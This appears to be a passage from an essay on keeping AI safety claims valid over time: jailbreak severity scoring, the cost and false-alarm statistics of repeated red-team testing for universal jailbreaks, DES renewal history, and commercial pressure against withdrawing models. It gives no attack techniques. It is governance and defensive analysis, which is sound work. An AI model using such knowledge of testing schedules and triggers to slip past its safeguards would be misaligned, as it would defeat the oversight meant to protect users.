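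The severity level of a jailbreak can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the level is 0. The level can also rise. A jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher gets no points for being easy to find, but gets full points once somebody publishes it. Developers therefore need to repeat the rating.

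Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. A shared scale would make withdrawal triggers easier to write, but developers would still need to attach a deadline and a fallback to each level before a score required anyone to act.

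### Cost and false alarms

Frequent testing is expensive, partly because the results are noisy. Suppose that at launch, skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at random moments, on average once per 100 hours of work. To detect a fall to 28 hours per jailbreak, a developer could pay for 280 hours of testing and raise the alarm if the testers find six or more. The test would give a false alarm about 7% of the time if the rate hadn't changed, and would miss the fall about 7% of the time if it had happened.

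This takes seven full-time testers every week. At $150 an hour, they cost nearly $1.3 million over seven months. A large AI company can afford that for its main product, but a small one probably can't. Automated attacks could do part of the work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards at $24 in the cyber domain alone, so some weaknesses are very cheap to find. Automation would still miss attacks that need an expert's judgement. A small developer could instead narrow its claim, for example by offering biology answers only to institutions it has checked.

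False alarms also accumulate, with an 87% chance of at least one over 30 weekly tests even if the safeguards stay as strong as they were at launch. A developer who had to withdraw the assistant after every alarm would soon look for a way to ignore the alarms.

A graded response makes false alarms tolerable. After one alarm, the developer could widen the filter's safety margin and repeat the test, then block biology questions only if the second test also raises an alarm. At the launch rate, any particular pair of tests has less than a 0.5% chance of giving two false alarms. Waiting an extra week uses little of the slack if the time needed for an attack falls at the assumed rate. If that time halves every month, the extra week uses nearly all the slack, and an attack takes just over 20 hours when the block begins. For the published jailbreak, the developer only needs to check that it works.

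### Renewal as a formality

An end date achieves little if everyone expects renewal, as the history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) suggests. The US government reviewed the standard every five years. In 1993, the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. NIST renewed the standard at the end of that year. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

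The review date worked as intended, and the evidence was available. But NIST had no public replacement standard in 1993, so withdrawal would have left users with no approved alternative. Reviewers have a real choice between renewal and withdrawal only if a replacement is ready. Developers therefore have a reason to build and test the fallback before launch, while they still have time, rather than when the claim is about to expire.

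Renewing a safety claim should also require new measurements, not just a new date on the old argument. Loba and colleagues warn against a "checklist" mentality, in which a company claims safety because it has completed the documents that standards and regulations require. They find that car companies often assemble the safety argument at the end of development. A company that treats the original argument as paperwork is likely to renew it without taking new measurements.

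### Commercial pressure

The hardest part of a withdrawal plan is carrying it out when the model earns money and competitors keep running theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found vague commitments, such as that a company "may consider" pausing, and unclear rights to veto a release. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. On risk governance, the median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the industry's best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer frameworks were more complete but still had "weak teeth", and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

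The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will sometimes accept delay. They are weaker evidence that companies will withdraw a model already in use, because stopping a training run or holding back a new model takes nothing away from existing customers. In the Fable 5 case, a government shut off access.

A less disruptive fallback would reduce the pressure to keep a claim in place. If biology questions above school level make up 2% of an assistant's use, blocking them is far less disruptive than closing the service, and managers are more likely to approve it. The claim can also expire by default, so that someone must sign to renew it. Giving the decision to a regulator or someone else outside the product's management would also help, though they would need access to the test results and the power to act on them.

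Strict triggers give developers a reason to test less often or hire less capable testers, because a bad result would force them to restrict the model. The claim should therefore specify the testing schedule and the testers' minimum skill, and count a missed test as a trigger.
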